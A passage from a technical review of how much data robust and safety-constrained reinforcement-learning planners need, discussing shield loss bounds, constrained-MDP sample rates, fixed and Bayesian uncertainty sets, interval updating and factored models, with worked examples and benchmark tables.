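The same happens in larger problems. If the states and actions are finite in number, the uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair and there is no safety limit, the planner needs to consider only a finite number of deterministic policies. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true value between the best policies and the next best. Once the bound on the loss is smaller than $\Delta$, the planner must choose one of the best policies whenever coverage holds. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\Delta^2$. This is compatible with the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound, which applies to the hardest environment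 for each sample size, because the hardest environments have smaller $\Delta$ as $n$ grows.

Under a safety limit, the loss may never make the final drop to zero, because the best safe policy may have to mix actions in exact proportions. In the two-route example, suppose the short route's true crash probability is 0.10 and the safety limit is 0.05. The best safe policy then takes the short route in half of all runs. The robust planner takes it in a share $0.05/u$ of runs, where $u$ is the upper bound on the crash probability, and this share reaches one half only if $u$ falls to 0.10. The loss is about 0.034 after 100 crashes in 1,000 trials and about 0.011 after 1,000 crashes in 10,000 trials. Ten times the data therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about three, consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

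### The bound with a safety limit

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for their budget shield. Let $Z$ be the largest absolute reward, so that returns lie between $-Z/(1-\gamma)$ and $Z/(1-\gamma)$, a range of $2Z/(1-\gamma)$. Their Theorem 4 states that, under coverage, the best policy the shield permits earns at most

$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_T,\qquad \epsilon_T=\min_{T}\left(\epsilon_\beta+\gamma^T+\frac{T\eta+g}{\kappa+T\eta+g}\right),$$

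less than the best safe policy in the true model. The quantity $\epsilon_T$ is therefore the largest possible loss as a share of the full range of returns. (If the shield sees only a simplified version of the state, the theorem also requires that the simplified history of a run determines the full one.)

The proof compares the best safe policy with one that follows it for $T$ steps and then switches to a policy that is safe under every model in the set. The rewards after step $T$ make up a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the total range, so switching loses at most that fraction. A later switch loses less reward but leaves more steps in which model errors can matter, and the total error over those steps is $T\eta$. The minimum over $T$ gives the best compromise between lost reward and model error.

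The term $g$ is the largest difference across all states between the exact worst-case risk $\beta(s)$ and the lowest violation probability achievable from that state in the true model. In the paper's terms, it is the distance between the two fixed points of the risk equation.

The safety margin $\kappa$ enters the formula because the planner can make a risky policy acceptable by mixing it with a safer one. Suppose that the best policy has a worst-case risk of $p+x$, which is too high, and that the safest policy has a worst-case risk of $p-\kappa$. If the agent uses the safest policy in a share $\lambda$ of runs, the mixture meets the limit when

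$$(1-\lambda)(p+x)+\lambda(p-\kappa)\le p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda\ge\frac{x}{\kappa+x}.$$

This is the last fraction in the theorem, with $x=T\eta+g$. The mixing rule in the two-route example works the same way. After ten clean trials, $x=0.3085-0.05=0.2585$ and $\kappa=0.05$, so $\lambda=0.838$ and the short route is again used in 16.2% of runs.

The remaining term, $\epsilon_\beta$, is zero if the planner computes the worst-case risks exactly. If it stops value iteration early and uses risks that are too high by up to $e$, then $\epsilon_\beta=e/(e+p-\beta(s_0))$, where $\beta(s_0)$ is the computed risk for the starting state. Reducing this term takes more computing time rather than more data.

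#### A worked example

Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa=0.1$, the computed risks are exact and $g=2\eta$. The formula becomes

$$\epsilon_T=\min_T\left(0.9^T+\frac{(T+2)\eta}{0.1+(T+2)\eta}\right).$$

The last column of the table gives the number of samples that would guarantee each value of $\eta$ in the model with 10,000 state-action pairs and two outcomes for each.

| Model error $\eta$ | Best $T$ | Largest loss, share of full range | Samples per state-action pair |
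|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 80% | 260,000 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 28% | 26 million |
| 0.0001 | 45 | 5.4% | 2.6 billion |
| 0.00001 | 66 | 0.8% | 260 billion |

The assumption $g=2\eta$ is favourable because it means errors hardly accumulate along the safest route. By contrast, in the example with twenty stretches of floor, an error of 0.04 per stretch changed the risk of the whole crossing by 0.46, more than eleven times as much.

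In this example, $\epsilon_T$ depends only on the ratio $\eta/\kappa$. If the margin is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same guarantee requires a tenth of the model error, which takes a hundred times as many samples. The margin $\kappa$ is a worst-case quantity, so it also changes with the data. Without the lift, for example, the delivery robot's margin was only 0.006 after 30 trials of the ramp, compared with 0.052 under perfect knowledge. Early samples can therefore both reduce the model error and widen the margin.

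The theorem also has a version for undiscounted returns, in which $H_{\max}\eta$ replaces $T\eta+g$ and there is no switching cost. $H_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the expected time until a run either breaks the requirement or reaches a part of the environment where it can no longer break it. If $H_{\max}$ is 20 steps, a margin of 0.1 and a model error of 0.001 limit the loss to about 17% of the range. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' general formula for $H_{\max}$ grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound is useful only when enough is known about the environment to justify a smaller $H_{\max}$.

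#### Why the experiments needed far less data

In the experiments with this shield, the robust agents' rewards came close to the reference with at most 20,000 samples per state-action pair. In the worked example, 20,000 samples allow a model error of 0.036, at which the theorem's bound on the loss is 95% of the range. The experiments used other discount factors, margins and transition probabilities, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large for the settings alone to explain.

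The bound is larger than the actual loss partly because the theorem assumes the safest policy might earn the lowest possible return. In the two-route example, the long route still earned 0.6, so the loss after ten clean trials was only 0.335. The theorem also uses the largest model error anywhere in the environment, but an agent in the Pacman maze loses nothing if the estimates are poor in corners that a good policy never visits. The loss can also drop abruptly to zero while the bound is still large, as it did with the shortcut.

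Theorem 4 is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for estimating how many samples a project needs. It shows that the loss approaches zero as the number of samples grows, and that this happens more slowly when the margin is narrow. A pilot run in a similar simulated environment is likely to give a better estimate of the number of samples needed.

### Does a strict limit always cost more data?

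The shield has to meet its limit exactly, and Vaswani and colleagues show that the dependence on the margin is not a weakness of worst-case planning. They study constrained MDPs, in which every step yields an ordinary reward and a constraint reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent must maximise the expected discounted sum of the ordinary reward while keeping that of the constraint reward at or above a threshold $b$. As with the shield, the planner can sample every state-action pair from a simulator.

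They compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and may miss the threshold by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and may not miss the threshold at all. The margin is the Slater constant $\zeta$, the highest achievable constraint return minus $b$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the samples needed per state-action pair are

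$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed rate is the same as for planning without any constraint. The strict rate is higher by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. Since constraint returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the product $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the margin $\zeta$ as a share of that range. With a margin of 10% of the range, the strict rate requires about 100 times as many samples as the relaxed rate, and with a margin of 1%, about 10,000 times as many.

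The mixing argument explains this factor. If the planner can estimate the constraint return only to within $e$, it has to aim about $e$ above the threshold to be sure of meeting it. It does this by mixing in the safest policy with a weight of roughly $e/\zeta$, which can reduce the return by up to $e/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the planner needs $e$ to be at most $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with this smaller error in the relaxed rate gives exactly the strict rate.

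Vaswani and colleagues reach these rates without an uncertainty set. Their algorithm builds a point estimate of the model and adds caution only by shifting the threshold $b$, rather than by assuming a worst case for every transition. It raises $b$ slightly when the constraint is strict and lowers it slightly when the constraint is relaxed. It then solves a series of ordinary MDPs with reward $r+\lambda c$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $c$ is the constraint reward. The weight $\lambda$ goes up after a policy misses the new threshold and down after a policy exceeds it. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies found.

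They also prove a lower bound that matches the strict rate and applies to every algorithm, so no planner, robust or otherwise, can avoid the $1/\zeta^2$ factor in general. Their result differs from Theorem 4 in that it constrains an expected discounted sum, while the shield limits the probability of ever breaking a requirement. Also, $\zeta$ is the margin in the true model, while $\kappa$ is the margin that remains after the planner has assumed the worst case. Their algorithm needs to know $\zeta$, but the planner can estimate it to within a factor of two from additional samples.

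Later papers find the same dependence in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers agents that learn by acting, without a simulator, in episodes of $H$ steps. The relaxed goal takes about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair and the strict goal about $H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, the same as above with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers agents that maximise long-run average reward, and its upper bound for the strict goal also grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

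When there are several requirements, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes each policy's smallest slack across them and defines the margin as the largest of these values. A robot that could easily avoid the stairs, or easily avoid people, may therefore still have a small margin if avoiding one brings it close to the other.

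An operator who can tolerate a small overshoot can use far less data. For example, if a risk of 11% is acceptable, the operator can give the planner a target of 10% and treat 11% as the actual limit. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the best policy at 10% earns less than the best policy at 11%, and the operator accepts that loss from the start.

### Sets that keep a fixed size

The uncertainty sets discussed so far shrink as data accumulate. Much of the literature instead uses sets whose radius is fixed in advance, to protect against differences between the simulator and the real environment or against changes over time. The planner centres the set on a nominal model and uses the samples only to estimate that model.

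With unlimited data, such a planner finds the best policy for the fixed set, called the robust optimum, but this policy can still have a loss above zero in the nominal model. Suppose the shortcut's true success rate is 0.7 and the planner subtracts 0.15 from whatever rate it observes. Once it has estimated the rate precisely, it computes a worst case of 0.55, chooses the reliable method and loses 0.1 in every run.

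More data can increase the loss here. After 50 trials, the observed rate is high enough for the planner to take the shortcut in about 22% of data sets, so the average loss is 0.078. After 500 trials, the planner takes the shortcut in less than 1% of data sets, and the average loss is 0.099. The loss grows because the planner finds the robust optimum more often, and that optimum earns less in the nominal model.

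Papers on fixed sets therefore measure a different error from $C(n)$. They ask how many samples bring a policy's worst-case value within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case value. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study this for three ways of measuring distance from the nominal model. For sets of radius $\rho$ that are rectangular by state-action pair, they find that a total of about

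$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

samples is enough, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. An earlier analysis had given a number that grew exponentially with the effective horizon, which suggested that robust problems were far harder than ordinary ones.

For sets that are rectangular only by state, the upper bounds are higher by a factor of $A$ or $A^2$, depending on the distance. The best robust policy for these sets may have to be random, so the proof must bound the estimation error for many more policies. Yang and colleagues also show that in large samples the estimated worst-case value is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt n$. A planner can use this to put a confidence interval around the estimate.

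The $\rho^2$ in the denominator is suspicious, because it implies that the number of samples becomes infinite as the set shrinks to a point. At $\rho=0$ the problem is just ordinary planning, which needs a finite number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this problem and one factor of $S$. For total variation sets of radius $\sigma$, they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples per state-action pair is about

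$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The robust problem needs the same number of samples as ordinary planning when $\sigma$ is below $1-\gamma$, and fewer when $\sigma$ is larger. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, it needs about a twentieth as many.

This is because the adversary brings the values of all states closer together. At every step, wherever the agent is, the adversary can move up to $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, so no state can be much better than that one. Shi and colleagues prove that worst-case values differ by at most $1/(\gamma\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})$ between states. With the same numbers, this bound is about 5, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP, so an error in an estimated probability has much less effect on the value.

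#### Why another distance can need more data

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures each change relative to the nominal probability by summing $(P(s')-P^0(s'))^2/P^0(s')$ over all next states, where $P^0$ is the nominal distribution. Shi and colleagues find that learning with sets defined by this divergence can take many more samples than ordinary learning. With a radius of about 1, it takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair, which is 100 times the ordinary number when $\gamma=0.99$. For very large radii, even the lower bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the radius.

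Rare events help to explain the difference. If a fall has nominal probability $q$, an adversary with a $\chi^2$ radius of $\sigma$ can raise it to $q+\sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}$. With $\sigma=1$ and $q=0.0001$, the worst-case probability is about 0.01, a hundred times the nominal one. When $q=0$, it stays at zero, because the adversary cannot create a transition that the nominal model rules out. The planner therefore has to find out whether the probability of a fall is 0 or 0.0001, which takes thousands of samples. With a total variation set, the same difference in $q$ would change the worst-case probability by only 0.0001.

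With total variation sets, a larger radius reduces the number of samples needed to find the robust optimum, but it can also move that optimum further from the policy that earns the most reward in the nominal model. A designer who chose a larger radius to save data could end up with a policy that earns less reward, and collecting more samples at that radius would not fix this.

### Guarantees for continuous states

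The bounds so far depend on the number of states, so they don't apply directly to a robot whose position and speed can take any value. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) extends the analysis to very general state and action spaces. In its model, the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Only the distribution of the disturbance is unknown. Each observed disturbance therefore gives information about transitions from every state, so the planner doesn't need separate samples for each one.

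The uncertainty set contains all distributions within a radius $\epsilon$ of the observed one, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of observations $N$ grows. Ramani emphasises that his guarantees are not comparable with those for fixed sets, because he measures performance under the true distribution. He proves that the certified value and the true value of the robust policy both converge to the best achievable value as $N$ goes to infinity. For finite $N$, he shows that the loss is at most $2\psi(\epsilon)\Delta$ under coverage, where the function $\psi$ depends on the chosen distance. The constant $\Delta$ depends on the environment and includes the largest one-step cost divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, the same horizon dependence as in the simulation lemma.

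The choice of distance matters more when the disturbance varies continuously than when it has finitely many outcomes. The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any finite list of observations is always 1, the maximum, so a set based on this distance would have to include every distribution to contain the true one. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far probability has to move, so a gust of 5.01 metres per second counts as close to one of 5.00.

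However, Wasserstein sets shrink slowly when the disturbance has many components. Ramani shows that with $m\ge3$ components, on the order of $\delta^{-m}$ observations are enough to keep the loss to at most $\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the permitted loss, not the error probability). Halving the guaranteed loss takes eight times the data for three components and 1,024 times for ten, compared with four times in the finite case. The result assumes that costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state and that the disturbance is very rarely extreme. The right radius depends in part on how rare extreme values are, which a planner with little data may not know.

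Ramani also gives an example in which point estimates cannot provide a reliable certificate at any sample size. For every odd number of observations, the true cost of the point-estimate policy exceeds its predicted cost half the time. The prediction is most reliable with two observations, when it holds with probability 0.75. More data bring the policy closer to the best one but do not make its certificate reliable. With enough data, a robust policy can have both a small loss and a valid certificate at any required confidence level.

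Finally, he considers samples from a simulator whose disturbances differ from the real ones. The bound on the loss is then the sum of two terms. The first depends on the radius of the uncertainty set and vanishes as data accumulate. The second is proportional to the distance between the simulated and real distributions, and more simulated data doesn't reduce it.

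## Getting narrower uncertainty sets from the same data

A planner that cannot collect more samples can sometimes build a narrower uncertainty set from the data it already has. It must then make up for the missing data with prior knowledge, an assumption about the environment's structure, extra computing time or a weaker guarantee.

### What a guarantee requires

As noted earlier, a certificate can be valid even if the uncertainty set misses the true model. Petrik and Russell prove a precise condition for this. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the chosen policy's worst-case value from state $s$, and let $a$ be the action it takes there. The certificate is valid if, in every state,

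$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\hat v(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\hat v(s').$$

The left-hand side, discounted and added to the immediate reward, equals $\hat v(s)$. The inequality therefore means that one step in the true model, followed by the worst-case values, is worth at least $\hat v(s)$. The same holds for every later step, so the policy's true value is at least $\hat v(s)$.

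The uncertainty set doesn't need to contain the true distribution, only one that gives $\hat v$ an expected value at least as low.

The earlier example of an action that leads to one of five states, with values from 1 to 5, shows how much this can reduce the loss. Suppose each state followed 20 times in 100 trials, so the estimated average value is 3. The table compares four ways to guarantee an average value with 95% confidence. The Bayesian rows start from a uniform prior, which treats all distributions over the five states as equally likely before the trials.

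| Method | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|
| L1 set that covers the whole distribution | 2.28 |
| Bayesian set that covers the whole distribution | about 2.5 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the average value only | 2.51 |
| Bayesian limit on the average value only | about 2.77 |

The planner would need about 1,000 trials to guarantee 2.77 with the L1 set. Hoeffding's inequality improves on that set without a prior because it bounds only the average. But it requires the five values to be fixed before the trials, whereas in a full MDP the planner computes them from the same data.

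Petrik and Russell also consider an intermediate case, in which the planner knows the order of the states from best to worst but not their values. The L1 bound then no longer includes the term $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of states. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the planner needs only about a sixth as many samples for the same radius, provided the order is right.

### Sets built from a prior

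A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. It can then draw many possible transition distributions for each state-action pair from the posterior. The simpler of Petrik and Russell's two methods takes the smallest L1 ball around their average that contains all but a share $\delta/(SA)$ of these draws, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The planner still optimises the worst case and uses the posterior only to decide the set's size.

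Their second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), adapts the set to the values that matter:

1. The planner starts a list with one guess at the next-state values.
2. For each state-action pair, it uses the posterior draws to find an average value that the true one exceeds with probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. It does this for every entry on the list.
3. It builds the smallest L1 ball that contains, for each entry, a distribution with an average no higher than that limit.
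4. It solves the robust MDP with these balls and obtains new worst-case values.
5. If the balls are also pessimistic enough for the new values, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the new values to the list and returns to step 2.

The loop might never end, so the planner can switch to the simpler sets wherever the final check still fails.

RSVF can use the same data to choose a policy and certify it because its Bayesian guarantee takes the data as given and treats the model as random. The values computed from the data are therefore fixed, and the planner can assess how likely the true model is to do worse. A standard confidence interval instead treats the model as fixed and the data as random, which makes the computed values random too.

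In the single-action test, Petrik and Russell found that RSVF overestimated the true value in about 5% of data sets, which is the permitted rate. They also tested the methods on two small MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard benchmark, the simpler Bayesian sets were only slightly better than Hoeffding-type sets because the prior was uninformative, but RSVF gave much tighter certificates. In a model of a growing animal population with 20 states and two actions, an informative prior helped both Bayesian methods. No robust method overestimated the true value in either MDP, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

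These tests measured the difference between the best policy's true value and the certified value, not $C(n)$.

The narrower sets also take more computing time. In the population test, the permitted error was 10% over 40 state-action pairs, or 0.25% each. With 1,000 posterior draws per pair, only two or three fall outside each limit, so the limit is rather imprecise, a problem that more draws would fix.

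#### A planner with the wrong prior

A wrong prior is a more serious problem. In the two-route example, the robot may always take the short route only if that route's crash probability is at most 0.05. Suppose the planner's prior for this probability is $\mathrm{Beta}(1,99)$, a beta distribution with mean 0.01. After $k$ crashes in $n$ trials, the planner's upper limit is exactly what the standard interval would give after $k$ crashes in $n+99$ trials, so the prior has the same effect on the limit as 99 crash-free trials that never took place.

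With the prior, the upper limit on the crash probability after ten trials without a crash is 0.033 instead of 0.31, so the robot always takes the short route. If the true crash probability is 0.02, this is the best safe policy, and the robot earns 0.335 more reward than it would without the prior.

If the true probability is 0.10, the robot is allowed to take the short route in at most half of its runs. With this prior and the mixing rule, the planner exceeds that share in more than 99% of data sets with ten trials. It still does so in 47% of data sets with 200 trials and 16% of those with 1,000, although its stated error probability is 2.5%. With a uniform prior, which counts as a single crash-free trial, the planner would choose a safe policy in every ten-trial data set.

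The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior. But under this prior, only about one environment in 34,000 has a crash probability of 0.10 or more, so the guarantee gives almost no protection to a planner that faces one.

### Sets built from the spread of the values

In offline reinforcement learning, some state-action pairs may be rare in the data or missing from them. For this setting, Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare a set that covers the true model with one that need not. The first is a total variation set. The second contains all distributions whose $\chi^2$ divergence from the observed one is at most

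$$\rho=\frac{48}{N(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of samples of that pair and $N$ is the size of the whole data set.

The adversary in a $\chi^2$ set can lower the average next-state value by about $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the next-state values. The error in an estimated average is also proportional to that standard deviation, and both the reduction and the error shrink as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. The reduction can therefore offset the likely error in the average even if the set doesn't cover every possible error in the distribution. If the likely next states have similar values, the planner loses little reward by planning for the worst case.

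The number of samples also depends on how well the data match the policy that the planner would like to find. A constant $C$ measures this. It is large if that policy often uses state-action pairs that are rare in the data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total numbers of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's value are

$$\text{covering set: }\ \frac{S^2C}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{value-based set: }\ \frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

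With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the second number is a thousand times smaller. It also matches the known lower bound for offline learning. This result holds only for data sets larger than about $1/((1-\gamma)SC\mu_{\min}^2)$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest pair that the data can contain. If that pair makes up one sample in 10,000 and $C=10$, the result holds only above about a million samples.

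Wang and colleagues describe the value-based set as a subset of the covering set, but their constants don't support this for small models. If an action has led to two states equally often, the adversary can shift more probability within the value-based set than within the covering set unless the model has more than 96 states. The paper's two test problems have 30 and 16 states. In these tests, robust planning reached the best policy with less data than planning from point estimates, which sometimes settled on a worse policy. This supports robust planning, but the test problems are too small to show the value-based set's predicted advantage over the covering set.

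The reduction in samples comes with a weaker guarantee. The theorem limits how much reward the planner can lose, but the computed worst-case value may be higher than the true value, so it is not a certified value. For any action the agent has tried, a $\chi^2$ set also rules out every outcome that has not yet followed that action. Such an outcome may hardly change the average reward but could still break a safety limit.

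### Intervals that update linearly

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* updates intervals with a simple weighted average. Every transition starts with an interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$ and two strengths, $\underline n\le\overline n$, which say how many trials the interval should count for. After $N$ new trials, $k$ of which led to the outcome in question, the new limits are

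$$\underline p'=\frac{n\,\underline p+k}{n+N},\qquad \overline p'=\frac{n\,\overline p+k}{n+N}.$$

The planner normally uses $n=\overline n$. It switches to $\underline n$ for the lower limits if the observed frequency of any outcome of the action is below that outcome's old lower limit, and for the upper limits if any frequency is above the outcome's old upper limit. The smaller strength gives the new data more weight when they conflict with the old limits. After the update, both strengths increase by $N$.

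The paper's experiments start with the interval $[0.0001,\,0.9999]$ and strengths of 5 and 10. If a robot crashes twice in ten trials, there is no conflict, and the limits become

$$\frac{10\times 0.0001+2}{20}\approx 0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10\times 0.9999+2}{20}\approx 0.60.$$

The strengths are now 15 and 20. If the next ten trials all finish without a crash, the observed crash rate of zero is below the old lower limit of 0.10, so there is a conflict. The success rate of 100% is also above its old upper limit of 90%, so the planner uses the smaller strength for both limits. The new interval is $[0.06,\,0.36]$, which has a width of 0.30, compared with 0.33 if the planner had used the larger strength. For an action with two outcomes, a conflict therefore makes the interval narrower, although surprising data would seem to call for more caution.

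#### No coverage guarantee

Linearly updating intervals have no coverage guarantee. Their width shrinks roughly as $1/N$, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. The table shows the consequences for a transition whose true probability is 0.5 when the planner processes all the trials in one update.

| Trials | Width of linearly updating interval | Width of 95% Hoeffding interval | Chance that the linear interval contains 0.5 |
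|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.27 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.086 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.027 | 7% |

Processing the data in batches makes little difference, because the two strengths always differ by only five trials. The intervals do converge to the true probability as data arrive, so an interval that misses it will move closer, but the planner may have issued many invalid certificates by then.

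In the paper's six test environments, with 100 repetitions each, the planner with linear intervals was always the first to find an optimal policy, although the Hoeffding-based planner did about as well in two of them. Its certified values were usually below the true ones. It was also the only planner that found the new optimal policy after the transition probabilities suddenly changed. For that test, the researchers capped the strengths so that old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely.

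The comparison with Hoeffding intervals is hard to interpret because of an error in the printed formula. Instead of dividing the permitted error probability by the number of transitions, as the union bound requires, the paper divides the half-width of the interval by that number. Its grid world has 1,450 transitions and a permitted error of 0.01. After 100 trials, the correct half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 1450/0.01)}{200}}\approx 0.25,$$

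while the printed rule gives $0.163/1450\approx 0.00011$. An interval that narrow around the observed frequency would contain a true probability of 0.55 only if the outcome occurred exactly 55 times in 100 trials, which has a chance of about 8%. The claimed 99% coverage of the whole model therefore doesn't follow from the printed rule. If the experiments used it, the linear intervals have yet to be compared with valid Hoeffding intervals.

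### Learning the parts of a system separately

A planner can also narrow its intervals without giving up coverage by using one observation to learn about many states. Suppose two robots move independently through a building with 100 positions. An ordinary MDP has 10,000 states, one for each pair of positions, and the planner has to learn about each state separately. A factored MDP describes each robot separately, so whenever the first robot leaves a position, the planner learns how that robot moves from there, wherever the second robot is.

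Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, compute exact intervals for each part and divide the permitted error among them in the usual way. The certificate is therefore valid with the stated confidence, provided the planner knows which parts affect each other. If the robots interfere with each other but the model treats them as independent, the guarantee does not apply.

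The adversary's problem also becomes harder. It must choose a distribution for each part, and the planner multiplies these to get the probabilities of joint outcomes. Suppose the first part fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that exactly one fails is then at most $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=0.58$. If the planner multiplies only the lower and upper limits to get a separate interval for each of the four joint outcomes, this probability can reach 0.70, because the intervals include combinations that no pair of independent parts can produce.

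Checking all combinations of extreme distributions gives the exact worst case, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Schnitzer and colleagues use McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that closely enclose the possible values of a product. The envelopes give 0.58 in the example and matched the exact worst case in all seven of the paper's benchmarks. In an aircraft model with 11,153 states, the exact method took 2,536 seconds and the envelopes took 44. Multiplying the limits took 6 seconds, but it lowered the certified probability of avoiding a collision from 0.73 to 0.65.

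The table shows how much data the factored planner saved. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded the value that an ordinary planner could certify after a million trajectories, then counted how many trajectories the factored planner needed to certify the same value. The confidence level was 99.99%.

| Benchmark | Certified value | Trajectories needed with factored model | Reduction | Time, ordinary / factored |
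|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, chance of avoiding collision | 0.50 | 60,000 | 17-fold | 872 s / 290 s |
| Two agents on a frozen lake, steps to goal | 72.84 | 16,000 | 63-fold | 9,591 s / 3,318 s |
| Stock trading, reward | 3.90 | 70,000 | 14-fold | 493 s / 85 s |
| Computer network, reward | 35.34 | 13,000 | 77-fold | 51,634 s / 3,108 s |
| Two drones, chance of safe delivery | 0.07 | 1,300 | 770-fold | 123,357 s / 2,555 s |

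The largest reduction is for a certificate of little use, which guarantees only a 7% chance of safe delivery. The savings also apply to certified values, so $C(n)$ need not fall correspondingly faster. Schnitzer and colleagues also plot the policies' true performance as a check, but they focus on the performance that can be guaranteed.

### Transitions that depend on common parameters

Several transition probabilities may depend on the same unknown quantity even if the system doesn't divide into parts. Suppose a robot slips with probability $\theta$ on a flat floor and $2\theta$ on a ramp. It has crossed the flat floor ten times without slipping, so the exact upper limit on $\theta$ from those crossings alone is 0.31. If it has also slipped in 100 of 1,000 trials on the ramp, $2\theta$ lies between about 0.08 and 0.12, so $\theta$ is at most 0.06 (before a small correction for using two intervals).

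Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, apply this idea to whole models. They assume the planner knows the formula for each transition probability but not the values of its parameters. The planner pools data from transitions with identical formulas. It computes an interval for each distinct formula, keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals, and then finds the smallest and largest values that each formula can still take. If the formulas are right and the original intervals have 99.9% coverage, the narrower ones do too.

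The table compares intervals before and after this last step for the smallest version of each benchmark. Each interval is the planner's range of possible values for the truly best policy, and both columns use the same 100,000 trajectories.

| Benchmark | Data shared between identical formulas only | Common parameters used as well |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, chance of avoiding collision | 0.670–0.814 | 0.719–0.767 |
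| Betting game, reward | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 |
| Mars rover, chance of success | 0–0.797 | 0.488–0.515 |
| Parallel betting, reward | 24.0–29.4 | 26.1–27.2 |

These numbers also bound $C(n)$, the reward lost to conservatism. Because no safety limit applies here, $C(n)$ is at most the best policy's true value minus its certified value when coverage holds. For the rover, that difference is at most 0.027 when the planner uses the common parameters. With the other intervals, the certified value is zero, so the bound is at least 0.488 and barely constrains the loss.

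The rover model has 191,868 states, and the extra step raised the computing time only from 92 to 115 seconds. The method is slower when there are many different formulas, because it solves two optimisation problems for each. The largest version of parallel betting has 185,209 formulas, and the calculation did not finish within two hours. Computing one range per parameter takes less computation and did finish, but it ignores relations between parameters and sometimes gave much wider results than the original intervals.

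#### A parameter that isn't really shared

The formulas can be wrong, and Schnitzer and colleagues show that a planner can sometimes detect this from the data. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, either at least one interval misses its true value, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, or the formulas are wrong. In the ramp example, suppose the robot had slipped in 100 of 1,000 trials on the flat floor as well. Then $\theta$ would have to be at least 0.08 to fit the flat-floor interval and at most 0.06 to fit the ramp interval, so the planner could reject the assumed relation and return to separate intervals.

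This check can miss an error if the planner has already pooled the data. Suppose a robot must cross twenty stretches of floor, and the planner assumes they are equally slippery. The robot actually falls with probability 0.01 on nineteen of them and 0.20 on the last, which has just been polished. After 100 trials on each stretch, a typical record has 39 falls in 2,000 trials. The pooled upper limit is then about 2.7% for every stretch, and there is no second interval to contradict it. If the safety limit for a route across the polished stretch is 5%, the planner will accept the route at four times the permitted risk.

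More data make this worse, because the pooled interval narrows around the wrong value. Separate records would show 20 falls in 100 trials on the polished stretch, and the exact interval for that count starts at about 13%. The planner can check for such differences before pooling, although small ones take many samples to detect.

### Limiting what the adversary can do across states

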